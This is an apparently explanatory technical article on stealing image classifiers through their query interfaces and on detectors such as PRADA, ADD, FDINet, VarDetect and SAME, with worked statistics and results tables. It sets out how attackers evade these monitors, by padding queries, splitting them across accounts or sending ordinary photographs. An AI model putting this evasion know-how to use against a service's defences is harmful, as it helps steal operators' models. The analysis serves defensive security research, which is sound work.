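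An extraction attacker can send photographs from another collection instead of computing images, as in the KnockoffNets attack. These photographs aren't modified copies of earlier queries, so no setting fixes the distances between them and a spike need not appear. The distances depend on the collection, as they do for an honest client. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated one attacker who used pictures of clothing to copy a digit classifier and another who used CIFAR-100 photographs to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. The shapes of their PRADA distance histograms were hard to tell from those of benign queries.

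The choice of collection can still affect the distances. For instance, if a digit classifier puts most pictures of clothing into two or three classes, each new picture has more earlier ones in its class to compare with, so its minimum distance tends to be smaller. This would shift the histogram gradually without adding a spike.

Attackers without photographs can train a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into images. Mei and colleagues describe generators trained to produce images that get confident predictions, or images on which the target and the substitute disagree. Neither goal determines how far apart the images are. A generator with varied output might produce distances like those of photographs, while one with little variety would produce near copies of a few pictures. Mei and colleagues consider PRADA unsuitable for these attacks, but they base this on histograms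 of photographs, so the shape for generated images remains uncertain.

Training the generator may also add near copies to the record. To increase disagreement, the attacker needs to know how the target's answer changes with each pixel. If they estimate this by sending slightly altered versions of each generated image, the record will contain a spike like that of NES. The spike need not appear if they use the substitute's gradients instead.

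### Shape and closeness

A normality test checks the shape of a histogram and ignores its position and width, so dividing every distance by 1,000 would not change the result. The test should respond to a spike beside a broad hump, but it may accept a single narrow bell curve, which is roughly what one batch of NES samples produces. A closeness test checks only whether distances fall below a threshold. It should detect the NES samples easily, but a Jacobian step of 0.1 on a CIFAR-sized image moves it a distance of 5.5 without clipping, which is not unusually close by the 5.07 standard. The table shows the responses expected from these distances when the tests use minimum distances over pixels.

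| Attack family | What sets the spacing | Expected shape | Should a normality test respond? | Should a closeness test respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian step | Every pixel moves by λ | Hump from seeds, spike at λ√n, some smaller distances in later rounds | Yes, while seeds and synthetic queries are both common | Only if λ is small or siblings nearly coincide |
| Random targets | Pixels move by up to λ | Wider peak below λ√n | Not if the peak falls among benign distances | Unlikely with a large λ |
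| Colour shifts | Each channel moves as a whole | Peak near λ√n, possibly exact repeats | Yes, if the peak stands apart | Mainly to repeats |
| Uniformly random images | Independent pixels | Narrow and nearly normal | Unlikely | No |
| Line search on the service | Each query halves the gap | Row of spikes crowding towards zero | Yes | Yes, after a few halvings |
| Gradient estimation | Small noise around one image | Tall spike near zero, small one at the step length | Uncertain, because one tight group can look normal | Yes |
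| Boundary following | Steps shrink with the remaining distance | Peak near zero with a long right tail | Yes | Yes, increasingly as the search proceeds |
| Photographs from another collection | The collection | Similar to benign traffic | Little or not at all | Only to duplicates in the collection |
| Generator network | A by-product of training | Uncertain | Uncertain | If the output repeats or the attacker sends altered copies |

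## How does the first detector, PRADA, test distances for normality?

PRADA is short for "Protecting against DNN (deep neural network) Model Stealing Attacks". Earlier monitors for simpler models measured how much of the input space a client had explored, or how close the client's queries came to the boundaries between classes. Juuti and colleagues objected that an honest client may also explore a large area, and that these methods did not carry over to neural networks. PRADA uses only the distances between queries. It keeps a separate record for each client and does not flag individual images.

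### From queries to a list of distances

PRADA goes through the same steps for every query x.

1. The classifier assigns x to a class c. If PRADA has no stored image from this client in class c, it stores x and records no distance.
2. Otherwise, PRADA measures the Euclidean distance from x to every stored image in class c. It adds the smallest of these, the minimum distance, to a list D that covers all classes.
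3. If the minimum distance is above a threshold T for that class, PRADA also stores x, so that it can compare later queries with it. The stored images of a class are its "growing set".
4. Once D holds more than 100 distances, PRADA sets aside any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W for the rest.
5. If W is below a cut-off δ, PRADA raises an alarm.

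Each class has its own T, which starts at 0. PRADA keeps a list of the minimum distances of the stored images, counting the first image as 0. Whenever it stores another image, it updates the threshold to

T = max(old T, mean − standard deviation),

using the mean and standard deviation of that list. Suppose the second image in a class is 10 from the first, and the third is 9 from its nearest neighbour. The list is then 0, 10, 9, with mean 6.3 and standard deviation 4.5, so T rises to 1.8. If the fourth image is a near copy at distance 0.5, PRADA adds 0.5 to D but does not store the image.

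This rule saves memory and computing time. If minimum distances followed a fixed normal distribution, about 16% of them would be more than one standard deviation below the mean, and PRADA would store the other 84% of images. In practice, out of 6,000 queries from a benign client, it stored only 3,374 when the images were MNIST digits and 1,804 when they were USPS digits. One reason is that T can never fall, whereas minimum distances shrink as stored images accumulate. T is also computed from a list that leaves out the short distances of rejected images, which pushes it up further.

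The stored images took up 1 to 2 megabytes per client for digits and about 30 megabytes for colour traffic signs. Juuti and colleagues estimate that a service with a few hundred simultaneous clients would need a few gigabytes, which is little for a cloud server.

The two comparison rules also affect the spikes that attacks produce. A Jacobian step moves an image a fixed distance from its parent, but PRADA measures that distance only if the classifier gives both images the same label. If the step crosses a class boundary, PRADA compares the new image with stored images of the other class, and the distance can be almost anything. If the step is shorter than T, PRADA doesn't store the new image. It then measures the distance of each later variant of the same parent from the parent or another stored image, which helps keep the spike at one distance.

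PRADA needs 101 distances before it can run the test, and the first image in each class contributes none. A client whose queries fall into all ten MNIST classes therefore reaches the test at query 111. With the 43 classes of the traffic-sign model, the test could start as late as query 144. PRADA then repeats the test on the client's whole history for every new query.

### The Shapiro–Wilk statistic

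Samuel Shapiro and Martin Wilk published their test in 1965. It sorts a sample of n values from smallest to largest, x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎, and compares them with the values expected from a normal sample of the same size. The statistic is

W = (a₁x₍₁₎ + a₂x₍₂₎ + … + aₙx₍ₙ₎)² / ((x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²),

where x̄ is the mean. The coefficients depend only on n. If m is the list of average positions of n sorted draws from a standard normal distribution, and V is the matrix of their covariances, then the coefficients are m′V⁻¹, scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

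W is the squared correlation between the coefficients and the sorted data (Real Statistics, *Shapiro-Wilk Expanded Test*). For a normal sample, plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line, and W is close to 1. Clusters, gaps and long tails bend the line and lower W.

The coefficients are symmetric in size, but negative for the lower half of the sample and positive for the upper half. For calculation by hand, PNNL's *Shapiro-Wilk Test for Normality*, a guide from a US national laboratory, therefore subtracts the smallest value from the largest, the second smallest from the second largest, and so on. It multiplies each difference by a coefficient, adds the results and squares the sum. For n = 7, the coefficients are 0.6233, 0.3031 and 0.1401, and the middle value has a coefficient of zero.

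Suppose a benign client's minimum distances are 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 14. The gaps are 8, 4 and 2, so the sum is

0.6233 × 8 + 0.3031 × 4 + 0.1401 × 2 = 6.479.

Its square is 41.98. The squared deviations from the mean of 10 add up to 42, so W = 41.98/42 = 0.999.

Now suppose an attacker sends three ordinary images, with distances of 9, 10 and 11, and four computed ones, each exactly 3 from its parent. The gaps are 8, 7 and 6, the sum is 7.949 and its square is 63.18. The squared deviations from the mean of 6 add up to 86, so W = 63.18/86 = 0.735. If seven distances were enough to run the test, PRADA would flag this client at any of the cut-offs that Juuti and colleagues report in detail.

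The most extreme values have the largest coefficients, so a few odd distances can lower W considerably. This effect is limited because PRADA first removes values more than three standard deviations from the mean. If an honest client sends a couple of duplicates, their near-zero distances are usually removed. But the rule also removes the distances from an attacker's first near copies, until there are enough of them to widen the standard deviation.

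Juuti and colleagues tried two other normality tests, Anderson–Darling and K-squared, and chose Shapiro–Wilk because W differed most between their benign and attack queries.

### Why δ is not a significance level

Statisticians usually convert W into a p-value, the probability that a normal sample would have a W at least as low. They reject normality if the p-value is below a chosen significance level, often 5%. PRADA instead compares W directly with δ, which gives different results because the distribution of W depends on the sample size.

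According to Real Statistics, ln(1 − W) is roughly normal for samples of 12 to 5,000 values, with a mean and standard deviation that depend on the sample size n. The table uses this approximation to show what a fixed cut-off of 0.96 means for normally distributed data.

| Distances in the sample | Cut-off for a 5% significance level | Probability that a normal sample has W below 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
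| 60 | 0.961 | about 5% |
| 101 | 0.975 | about 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.986 | about 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | practically zero |
| 5,000 | 0.9993 | practically zero |

If a client's distances were normal and independent, a δ of 0.96 would almost never cause a false alarm. Real distances are neither normal nor independent. Minimum distances need not be normal even for random images, and they depend on each other because the same image can be used in more than one of them. *The Shapiro-Wilk and Related Tests for Normality* (2015), a set of MIT course notes, explains that when a distribution isn't normal, W settles below 1 as the sample grows, perhaps at 0.985 if the distribution is close to normal.

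A significance test would therefore be a poor alarm. With 5,000 distances, a 5% test rejects any W below 0.9993, so it would flag an honest client whose W had settled at 0.985. A fixed δ would not flag that client, however many images they send. It limits how far the distribution of distances may depart from a bell curve, and the operator has to choose it.

If distances were spread evenly between two values, W would approach 3/π, or about 0.955, as the number of distances grows. This passes at δ = 0.95 but fails at 0.96. For the Gumbel distribution, which minimum distances can approach, the limit is about 0.94. Removing the values beyond three standard deviations raises it to about 0.97, so the outlier rule alone could determine whether PRADA accepts such a client at δ = 0.96.

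Juuti and colleagues suggest that an operator set δ to the highest value that causes no false alarms during a training period with only benign queries. Their 2019 conference slides list δ as a "parameter to be defined".

### The experiments

PRADA was tested on two classifiers. One recognised MNIST digits with about 98% accuracy, and the other recognised 43 kinds of road sign with about 95% accuracy. The road-sign images came from GTSRB, a German collection of photographs, and were resized to 32 by 32 pixels.

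The hostile queries came from four extraction attacks: Papernot's Jacobian step, the line search of Tramèr and colleagues, and two attacks introduced with PRADA, one using random targets and the other colour shifts. The colour-shift attack was run only against the road-sign model. The line search began with 5,000 random images, and the other attacks began with ten real images per class, or 100 for digits and 430 for road signs. Each attack's queries were replayed in their original order to find when PRADA first raised an alarm.

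Each of the 30 simulated benign clients drew its 6,000 images at random from one collection. Against the digit model, five clients used MNIST, five used USPS and five used random noise. Against the road-sign model, five used GTSRB, five used BTS (a Belgian set of traffic signs) and five used random noise. PRADA cannot produce false positives in any client's first two 50-query chunks, because it does not yet have enough distances to run.

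The PRADA paper also simulates a self-driving car that photographs each sign repeatedly as it approaches. The simulation uses 207 GTSRB sequences of 30 pictures each, or 6,210 images. It shuffles the order of the sequences but keeps the pictures within each sequence together. The paper repeats the test five times.

The table gives the number of queries each attacker had sent when PRADA raised the alarm.

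| Model | δ | False positive rate (chunks) | Jacobian step | Random targets | Colour shifts | Line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.95 | 0.0% | 120 | 140 | not tested | 5,560 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.0% | 120 | 130 | not tested | 5,560 |
| GTSRB | 0.87 | 0.0% | 430 | missed | 550 | 5,020 |
| GTSRB | 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | missed | 480 | 5,020 |
| GTSRB | 0.94 | 0.1%, without the car sequences | 430 | 440 | 440 | 5,020 |

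On MNIST, PRADA caught the two Jacobian-based attacks soon after they switched from real to synthetic images. It detected the Jacobian-step attack at query 120, when about 90 of the recorded distances came from seeds and 20 from synthetic queries, so a spike containing less than a fifth of the distances was enough to trigger detection. The test had been running for only about ten queries, so PRADA could hardly have detected the attack much sooner.

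PRADA took longer to catch the line search because the client's record already contained about 5,000 distances between random images, which fit a normal distribution well. On MNIST, the attacker sent about 560 search queries before W fell below δ. Juuti and colleagues do not consider this delay a problem, since the attack hardly works on neural networks. They estimate that the attack would need far more than 500,000 queries to succeed.

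Two of the road-sign results are hard to explain. PRADA apparently caught the line search after only 20 search queries, or 0.4% of the client's record. If the random images before them gave a W close to 1, so few values could not bring it below 0.87, especially after PRADA had removed the outliers. PRADA also flagged the Jacobian-step attack at query 430, just as the seeds ran out. The seeds alone probably didn't cause this, because the random-target attack also started with 430 seeds and went undetected at the same δ. The experiments may have used a program that differed from the published algorithm, or the counts may be imprecise. In either case, the road-sign figures are weaker evidence of PRADA's speed than the MNIST figures.

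PRADA did not detect the random-target attack at δ = 0.87 or 0.90 because the attack's large steps produced distances that happened to match those of real road signs. At δ = 0.94, PRADA detected the attack after 440 queries but also raised many false alarms for the simulated car.

### What the attacker has by the time of the alarm

An early alarm limits the damage only if the attacker has learned little by then. Juuti and colleagues use substitute models trained on the seeds alone to estimate how much the attacker has learned. The table compares these models' agreement with the target to the agreement after the full attack of more than 100,000 queries.

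| Attack | Model | Agreement from seeds alone | Agreement after the full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian step | MNIST | 40.0% | 95.1% |
| Random targets | MNIST | 82.9% | 97.9% |
| Jacobian step | GTSRB | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Random targets | GTSRB | 32.0% | 47.6% |
| Colour shifts | GTSRB | 32.0% | 62.5% |

The same 100 digits gave 40.0% agreement in one attack and 82.9% in the other, mainly because Juuti and colleagues searched for better training settings for their own attack. So if an operator cut off the second attacker at query 130, the attacker would still have a fairly good copy of the digit classifier. With 50 real digits per class and no synthetic queries, agreement reached 93%.

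The alarm is more useful against an attacker who wants to use the substitute to build adversarial examples. In the random-target attack on MNIST, images made to receive a particular wrong label from the substitute got that label from the target 6.5% of the time with seeds alone and 39.3% after the full attack, so most of that success came from the synthetic queries.

After an alarm, the operator can block the client. Juuti and colleagues also suggest returning the second or third most likely class, so that the attacker trains on wrong labels without noticing. If the alarm were false, an honest client would get wrong answers without warning.

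### Road signs from an approaching car

Pictures of one sign taken from an approaching car resemble each other, but the first picture of a new sign may differ greatly from anything the client has sent before. The client's distances are therefore a mix of short ones within sequences and long ones between them, which is roughly the pattern PRADA looks for in an attack. W measures only the shape of the distribution, so it can't distinguish short distances produced by a camera from those produced by an attack program.

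At δ = 0.94, the GTSRB clients without sequences had false alarms in 0.1% of chunks, but the car clients had so many that Juuti and colleagues left those clients out of the average. They had to lower δ to 0.87 to eliminate false alarms for every client, and at that setting PRADA missed the random-target attack.

The false positive rate of 0.6% at δ = 0.90 is an average over four kinds of traffic with different rates: GTSRB, BTS, random noise and car sequences. Lowering δ can't create new alarms, so the first three averaged at most 0.1% at this setting. If all four count equally, the car clients had alarms in about 2% of their chunks (4 × 0.6% − 3 × 0.1% = 2.1%). That is two or three chunks for each run of 6,210 pictures, so every simulated car may have set off an alarm.

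Distances between GTSRB images also departed from a normal distribution when clients picked the images at random. The collection contains up to 30 photographs of each physical sign, so random picks may include several views of one sign, which probably explains part of the departure. The Belgian signs gave nearly normal distances. Two honest clients of the same classifier can therefore need different values of δ, so Juuti and colleagues base δ on the service's expected use as well as its model.

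### What 30 simulated clients can show

Juuti and colleagues report no false alarms on MNIST at δ = 0.96 and describe δ in their slides as "optimized". They don't describe checking this setting on a separate group of benign clients. An operator who picks the highest δ that causes no false alarms will always see a false-alarm rate of zero for the clients used to pick it, but the rate for new clients may be higher.

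To estimate how much higher, suppose N benign clients behave like random draws from the service's customers, and the operator sets δ at the lowest W that any of them reached. The next customer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the N + 1, so the probability that they go lower and cause a false alarm is 1/(N + 1). For the 15 clients of the MNIST model, this is 1/16, or about 6%. With 95% confidence, we could say only that the rate among new clients is below 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of customers would set off an alarm, an operator would need about 300 clients. A δ somewhat below the lowest observed W would give a lower rate, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

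The number of chunks makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Fifteen clients with 120 chunks each give 1,800 tests, but the tests are not independent, because PRADA tests a client's whole history every time. By the hundredth chunk, nearly all the distances in a test were also in the previous one, so a client who passes one test will probably pass the next.

The clients are not independent either. The MNIST clients apparently drew their 6,000 digits from the test set, which has 10,000 images. Any two would then share about 3,600 images, or 60% of their queries. A third of all the clients sent random noise, which no ordinary customer would do. Noise clients help check that PRADA does not depend on a particular kind of image, but they are of little use for estimating how often real customers would set off an alarm.

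The experiment therefore shows that honest traffic from several image collections can pass at the same δ, but it does not establish a false positive rate. The traffic that passed included digits in a different style from those the classifier had learned, which detectors that compare queries with the training data might flag as unfamiliar. However, each simulated client used only one collection and, apart from the car, picked images at random. A real customer might send holiday pictures one week and product photographs the next.

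### The cost of imitating benign traffic

Juuti and colleagues also estimated how many extra queries an attacker would have to send for the distances to look normal enough to pass the test. They assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm and the value of δ, although the operator would try to keep δ secret.

| Attack | MNIST: attack queries | MNIST: extra queries | GTSRB: attack queries | GTSRB: extra queries |
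|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian step | 1,600 | 14,274 | 6,680 | 41,160 |
| Random targets | 1,600 | 4,764 | 6,680 | 19,986 |
| Colour shifts | not tested | not tested | 6,680 | 39,972 |
| Line search | 10,000 | 79,980 | 10,000 | 99,990 |

There are 3 to 10 times as many extra queries as original ones, so at a fixed price per query, the attack would cost 4 to 11 times as much. This might deter someone who wants to save on prediction fees, but probably not someone with a large budget who wants to attack the classifier.

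The authors call the estimate a lower bound because they simulated only the distances, not images that would produce them. Several methods they tried for creating such images failed, so the real number of extra queries could be higher. However, these failures do not rule out a better method or show that the simulation used as few extra queries as possible.

The estimate also applies only to attackers who hide by adding queries. On road signs, the random-target attack evaded PRADA at δ = 0.87 without added queries, so the table's figure of 19,986 is for δ = 0.94. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts, since PRADA examines each client separately. An attacker with enough ordinary photographs may not need to disguise anything. When Mei and colleagues later tested PRADA on such attacks, they found only a subtle difference in W between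 malicious and benign queries.

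## Do distances reveal a copy made with ordinary photographs?

Knockoff Nets is the standard attack for copying a classifier with existing photographs. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) showed that it can produce a good copy using random images from a different source than the classifier's training data.

### Copying with other people's pictures

The attacker collects photographs, sends them all to the target classifier and records the probability it gives to each class. They then train their own network on these pairs of images and answers, usually starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The pictures need not show anything the target was built to recognise. If the attacker sends a picture of a sofa to a classifier of bird species, the answer shows how the classifier responds to certain colours and shapes, even though it doesn't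 describe the sofa.

A refined version uses reinforcement learning to choose the images, which saves queries in some settings. Orekondy and colleagues copied a commercial image-analysis service reasonably well for as little as $30, according to the abstract of *Knockoff Nets*. The attack is still used as a benchmark, for instance in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

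*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that copying a model with ordinary photographs takes thousands of queries, compared with millions for attackers who generate their own images. A longer version of the paper by Mei and colleagues gives a figure of 6 million queries for Knockoff Nets, which is hard to reconcile with their experiments, where the attacker had at most 60,000 images.

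In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated the attack on five classifiers with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The copies reached between 75% and 97% of their targets' accuracy. The conditions favoured the attack because each copy started from the same pre-trained network as its target. When the target was a small road-sign network trained from scratch, with 91.5% accuracy, the copy reached only 54.5%.

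The copy's accuracy also depends on what the service returns. When the service returned only labels instead of probabilities, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 18.0% for a copy of a classifier with 200 bird species, but only from 92.4% to 91.6% for a copy of a road sign classifier. The photographs must also be varied. Attackers who sent only retina scans to the other four classifiers got copies with accuracies between 3.9% and 41.9%.

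### Why the distances look ordinary

The pixel distance between two pictures doesn't depend on the classifier that receives them. An ordinary customer might send CIFAR-100 photographs, which cover 100 classes, to a CIFAR-100 classifier, and someone copying a CIFAR-10 classifier might send it the same photographs. The distances between the photographs would be identical. PRADA compares pictures that the classifier puts in the same class, so its records of the two senders can differ only if the classifiers group the pictures differently.

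In Mei and colleagues' retest of PRADA, the attacker's distance histograms resembled benign ones and hardly changed when CIFAR-10 images made up 10% to 30% of the attacker's queries.

They then measured how many attack queries PRADA catches, reporting the share that pass when the threshold lets 95% of benign queries pass. The table converts that share into a detection rate at a 5% false positive rate, both counted per query. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing. The ADD columns show results for their own detector, described below.

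| Classifier | Benign images | Attack images | PRADA | ADD | ADD window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | FashionMNIST | 4.4% | 100% | 8 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 4.8% | 100% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 4.5% | 100% | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 29.8% | 88.9% | 256 |
| Flower-17 | Flowers | Indoor scenes | 82.4% | 100% | 32 |
| MNIST | USPS, ten digits | FashionMNIST | 0.0% | 92.0% | 16 |
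| MNIST | USPS, seven digits | FashionMNIST | 2.0% | 87.5% | 16 |
| MNIST | USPS, three digits | FashionMNIST | 74.9% | 85.5% | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nine classes | CIFAR-100 | 50.8% | 98.9% | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, seven classes | CIFAR-100 | 18.3% | 98.6% | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, three classes | CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | 98.2% | 16 |

Flagging 5% of all queries at random would catch 5% of the attack queries, so PRADA was no better than chance in the first three rows. The AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random benign query as more benign than a random attack query, so guessing would score 50%. PRADA scored 63.0% for the digit classifier and 41.8% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. For CIFAR-10, then, the attacker's distances usually looked *more* normal than the honest user's, although W was slightly lower for the attack in Mei and colleagues' histograms. The direction of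 this small gap in W apparently varies.

PRADA did better in some other rows, probably because of the benign traffic rather than anything it detected about the attack itself. In the last three rows, the attack images come from the same collection and only the benign images change, yet the detection rate moves from 51% to 18% to 80%. When benign users send images from fewer classes, PRADA has more images to compare within each class, which changes the benign distances. The threshold depends on the benign traffic, so the same attack can fall on either side of it.

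### Comparing queries with the training data

If the queries look ordinary when compared with one another, an operator can compare them with the images the classifier was built for. For this comparison, Mei and colleagues explicitly assume that benign queries are generally more similar in content to the training data than an attacker's queries are, and that the target classifier's own features capture the difference.

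The detector, Account-aware Distribution Discrepancy (ADD), uses features, the numbers that the target network computes just before it picks a class. It models each class's features as a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, which a mean vector and a covariance matrix describe completely. The operator calculates both for every class from the training images and stores them.

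While the service runs, ADD keeps a sliding window of the N most recent feature vectors from each account. For every new query, it sorts the window by predicted class and calculates the mean m and covariance S of each group. It compares these with the stored mean μ and covariance Σ of the same class, using the squared Fréchet distance:

d = ‖μ − m‖² + tr(Σ + S − 2(ΣS)^½).

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The account's score is the average of d over the classes in the window, weighted by the number of queries in each class.

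Suppose there is only one feature, and its standard deviation is 1 in every training class. In a window of 64 queries, 48 are in class A and 16 are in class B. The class A queries have a mean that differs from the training mean by 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The class B queries have a mean that differs by 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The distances are 9 for class A and 1.25 for class B. Weighted by each class's share of the queries, they give a score of 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1.25 = 7.06. If the score is above a threshold, the service returns a random label.

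The windows of 8 in the table are too small to estimate a covariance, because with ten classes most groups would contain one image or none. If ADD counts the covariance of a single image x as zero, the distance becomes ‖μ − x‖² + tr(Σ), which is the squared distance from the class centre plus a constant. With a short window, ADD therefore mostly averages each query's squared distance from its class centre.

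Averaging alone can explain much of the improvement over detectors that judge one image at a time. Suppose attack queries score one standard deviation higher than benign ones on average, and all scores are normal and independent. At a false positive rate of 5%, a test of single queries catches 26% of attack queries. The mean of 16 queries has a quarter of the standard deviation, so the same difference is now four standard deviations, and the test catches 99% of groups of 16 attack queries. Detection on CIFAR-100 needed a much longer window of queries because the attack images, from CIFAR-10, are close to what a CIFAR-100 classifier normally receives.

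ADD needs little memory or time. A window of 64 vectors with 256 numbers each takes 64 kilobytes per account, compared with 1 to 30 megabytes for PRADA's stored images, and the check adds less than 5 milliseconds per query. In simulated Knockoff Nets attacks with windows of 64 (256 for CIFAR-100), the random labels cut the copy's accuracy from 87.1% to 10.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 49.3% to 5.2% for CIFAR-100. ADD also ruined the copies made by attackers who trained a generator, lowering the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 copy from 91.1% to 10.5%.

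ADD has a weakness when an account is new. To spare new customers false alarms, it initially fills the window with random training images, so with N = 64 the client must send 64 queries to replace them all. A shorter window replaces them sooner and is harder to dilute with benign-looking images. If one benign-looking image in ten is enough to avoid detection, an attacker can send nine other images for each benign-looking one when the window is long, but only three when N = 4.

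### Distances to typical training images

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, keep individual distances instead of summarising each class by a mean and covariance. For each class, the operator picks K training images that the classifier labels with high confidence, called anchors. When a query x arrives and the classifier puts it in class c, the detector measures the Euclidean distance from x to each anchor of that class at L different layers of the network:

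I(l, j) = ‖Fˡ(x) − Fˡ(anchor j)‖,

where Fˡ is the output of layer l. The K × L distances form the query's feature distortion index. Yao and colleagues used five layers, with 100 anchors per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the other classifiers, so each query yields 500 or 100 numbers.

A small neural network turns these numbers into a vote of benign or attack. To train it, the operator needs the classifier's training images as benign examples and another collection of images to represent the attack. FDINet averages the votes over a batch of 50 or 500 queries from one client and raises an alarm if the average is more than three standard deviations above the mean for benign validation data.

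The experiments covered classifiers for CIFAR-10, road signs, celebrity faces (sorted by gender) and skin lesions. Each of six attacks sent 50,000 queries. The table gives the detection rate and then the false positive rate for Knockoff Nets, both apparently counted by batch.

| Classifier | PRADA, 500 queries | FDINet, 50 queries | FDINet, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% / 36% | 80.3% / 4.1% | 90% / 0% |
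| GTSRB | 0% / 9% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| CelebA | 3% / 6% | 83.9% / 0.3% | 93% / 0% |
| Skin lesions | 28% / 1% | 88.7% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

These results support the retest by Mei and colleagues. For three of the four classifiers, PRADA flagged honest traffic more often than Knockoff Nets traffic, although it caught 97% to 100% of the batches from a Jacobian attack at the same settings. Yao and colleagues also report that PRADA caught nothing at 50 queries, but the published algorithm doesn't run its test until it has more than 100 distances, so this result has little to do with the distances themselves.

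The same experiments help show whether a normality test can detect generated images. PRADA caught between 1% and 34% of batches from two attacks that train a generator, so the distances in most batches passed the test. FDINet caught at least 97% of batches from the same attacks with 50 queries.

FDINet probably detects copying with ordinary photographs less reliably than its figures suggest. On three of the four tasks, the detector's training images and the attacker's queries came from separate parts of the same collection. On the fourth, CelebA, the detector was trained on one set of faces and the attacker sent another, and the detector missed 16% of the batches of 50 queries. The false positive rates of zero also come from few batches. At 500 queries per batch, 50,000 images make 100 batches, and no alarms in 100 independent batches would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

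An attacker who knows the detection method can also alter the photographs. Yao and colleagues tested an attacker who had a few training images and a public network, and who changed each photograph slightly to move its features towards those of the training images. The detection rate for Knockoff Nets fell to 32–51% on CIFAR-10 and 56–64% on skin lesions, depending on the public network, but stayed above 99% on road signs.

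### Two detectors that need no sample of the attack

VarDetect, from Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, trains a separate network to compress each image into 32 numbers. The operator trains it so that the classifier's training images land in one region, and copies of them with added noise in another. The hope is that unfamiliar images of any kind will land nearer to the noisy copies. VarDetect then compares an account's last 100 queries with the training images by their maximum mean discrepancy,

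MMD = ‖mean of φ(query) − mean of φ(training image)‖,

where φ maps each image to a long list of features, chosen so that the MMD tends to zero for large samples from the same distribution.

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on classifiers of clothing, house numbers and road signs, with attackers who sent random noise, altered training images or ImageNet photographs. They report whether an alarm occurred at a given threshold, but not detection or false positive rates. At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect flagged every attack and no benign user on all three tasks. At 1.0, it missed the attack that used photographs on two of the tasks. When it blocked attackers automatically at 0.25, the accuracy of copies made with photographs fell from 92.6% to 15.7% for house numbers and from 94.0% to 6.7% for road signs.

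SAME, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, keeps no history and scores each query separately. A network that has learned to restore partly hidden training images produces a reconstruction x̂ of the query x, which tends to be poor if the image is unfamiliar. A second classifier, trained on reconstructions, then labels x̂. The score combines the two discrepancies,

S(x) = α‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α)‖F(x) − G(x̂)‖²,

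where F is the target, G is the second classifier and α sets their relative weight. The second term is there for Jacobian attacks, whose images are small alterations of real ones and are easy to reconstruct.

With its threshold set to catch 95% of Knockoff Nets queries, SAME flagged 1.3% of benign queries to an MNIST classifier when the attacker sent 1,000 images. It flagged 44% of benign queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier when the attacker sent 6,000 CIFAR-100 images. The CIFAR-10 result is somewhat uncertain because its AUROC is 92.5% in the paper's text but 84.0% in the table. ADD completely separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with a window of eight queries, which again suggests that much of the gain comes from judging several queries together.

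### An attacker with the right kind of photographs

All these detectors look for images unlike the target's normal inputs. Atli and colleagues tried the simplest version of this idea in 2019. They took a network trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer, and trained it to distinguish the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. It classifies each query separately. The table shows how well the attack worked on each target and how well the detector recognised another 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

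| Target's task | Target accuracy | Copy accuracy | Detection rate (queries) | False positive rate (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 71.1% | 53.5% | 99% | 1% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 98.1% | 94.8% | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 96% | 4% |
| Bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 93% | 7% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 63% | 44% |

Pal and colleagues object that the method assumes access to the attacker's images. The objection is partly fair, but detection rates barely changed when the attacker switched to OpenImages, a collection new to the detector. A more serious problem is that the detector performed close to chance on the everyday-objects classifier, which shares 42% of its class names with ImageNet.

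Atli and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows the target's task and can collect enough unlabelled images of the right kind is virtually undetectable. They argue for this and do not measure it, but the argument can be made exact. Let P be the distribution of benign queries and Q that of attack queries. For any test whatever,

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. For n independent queries, the right-hand side is at most n × TV(P, Q). If the distance for one query is 0.0005, no test of 50 queries can have a detection rate more than 2.5 percentage points above its false positive rate, while a test of 500 queries might manage 25 points. If P and Q are the same, the two rates are equal however many queries the operator collects.

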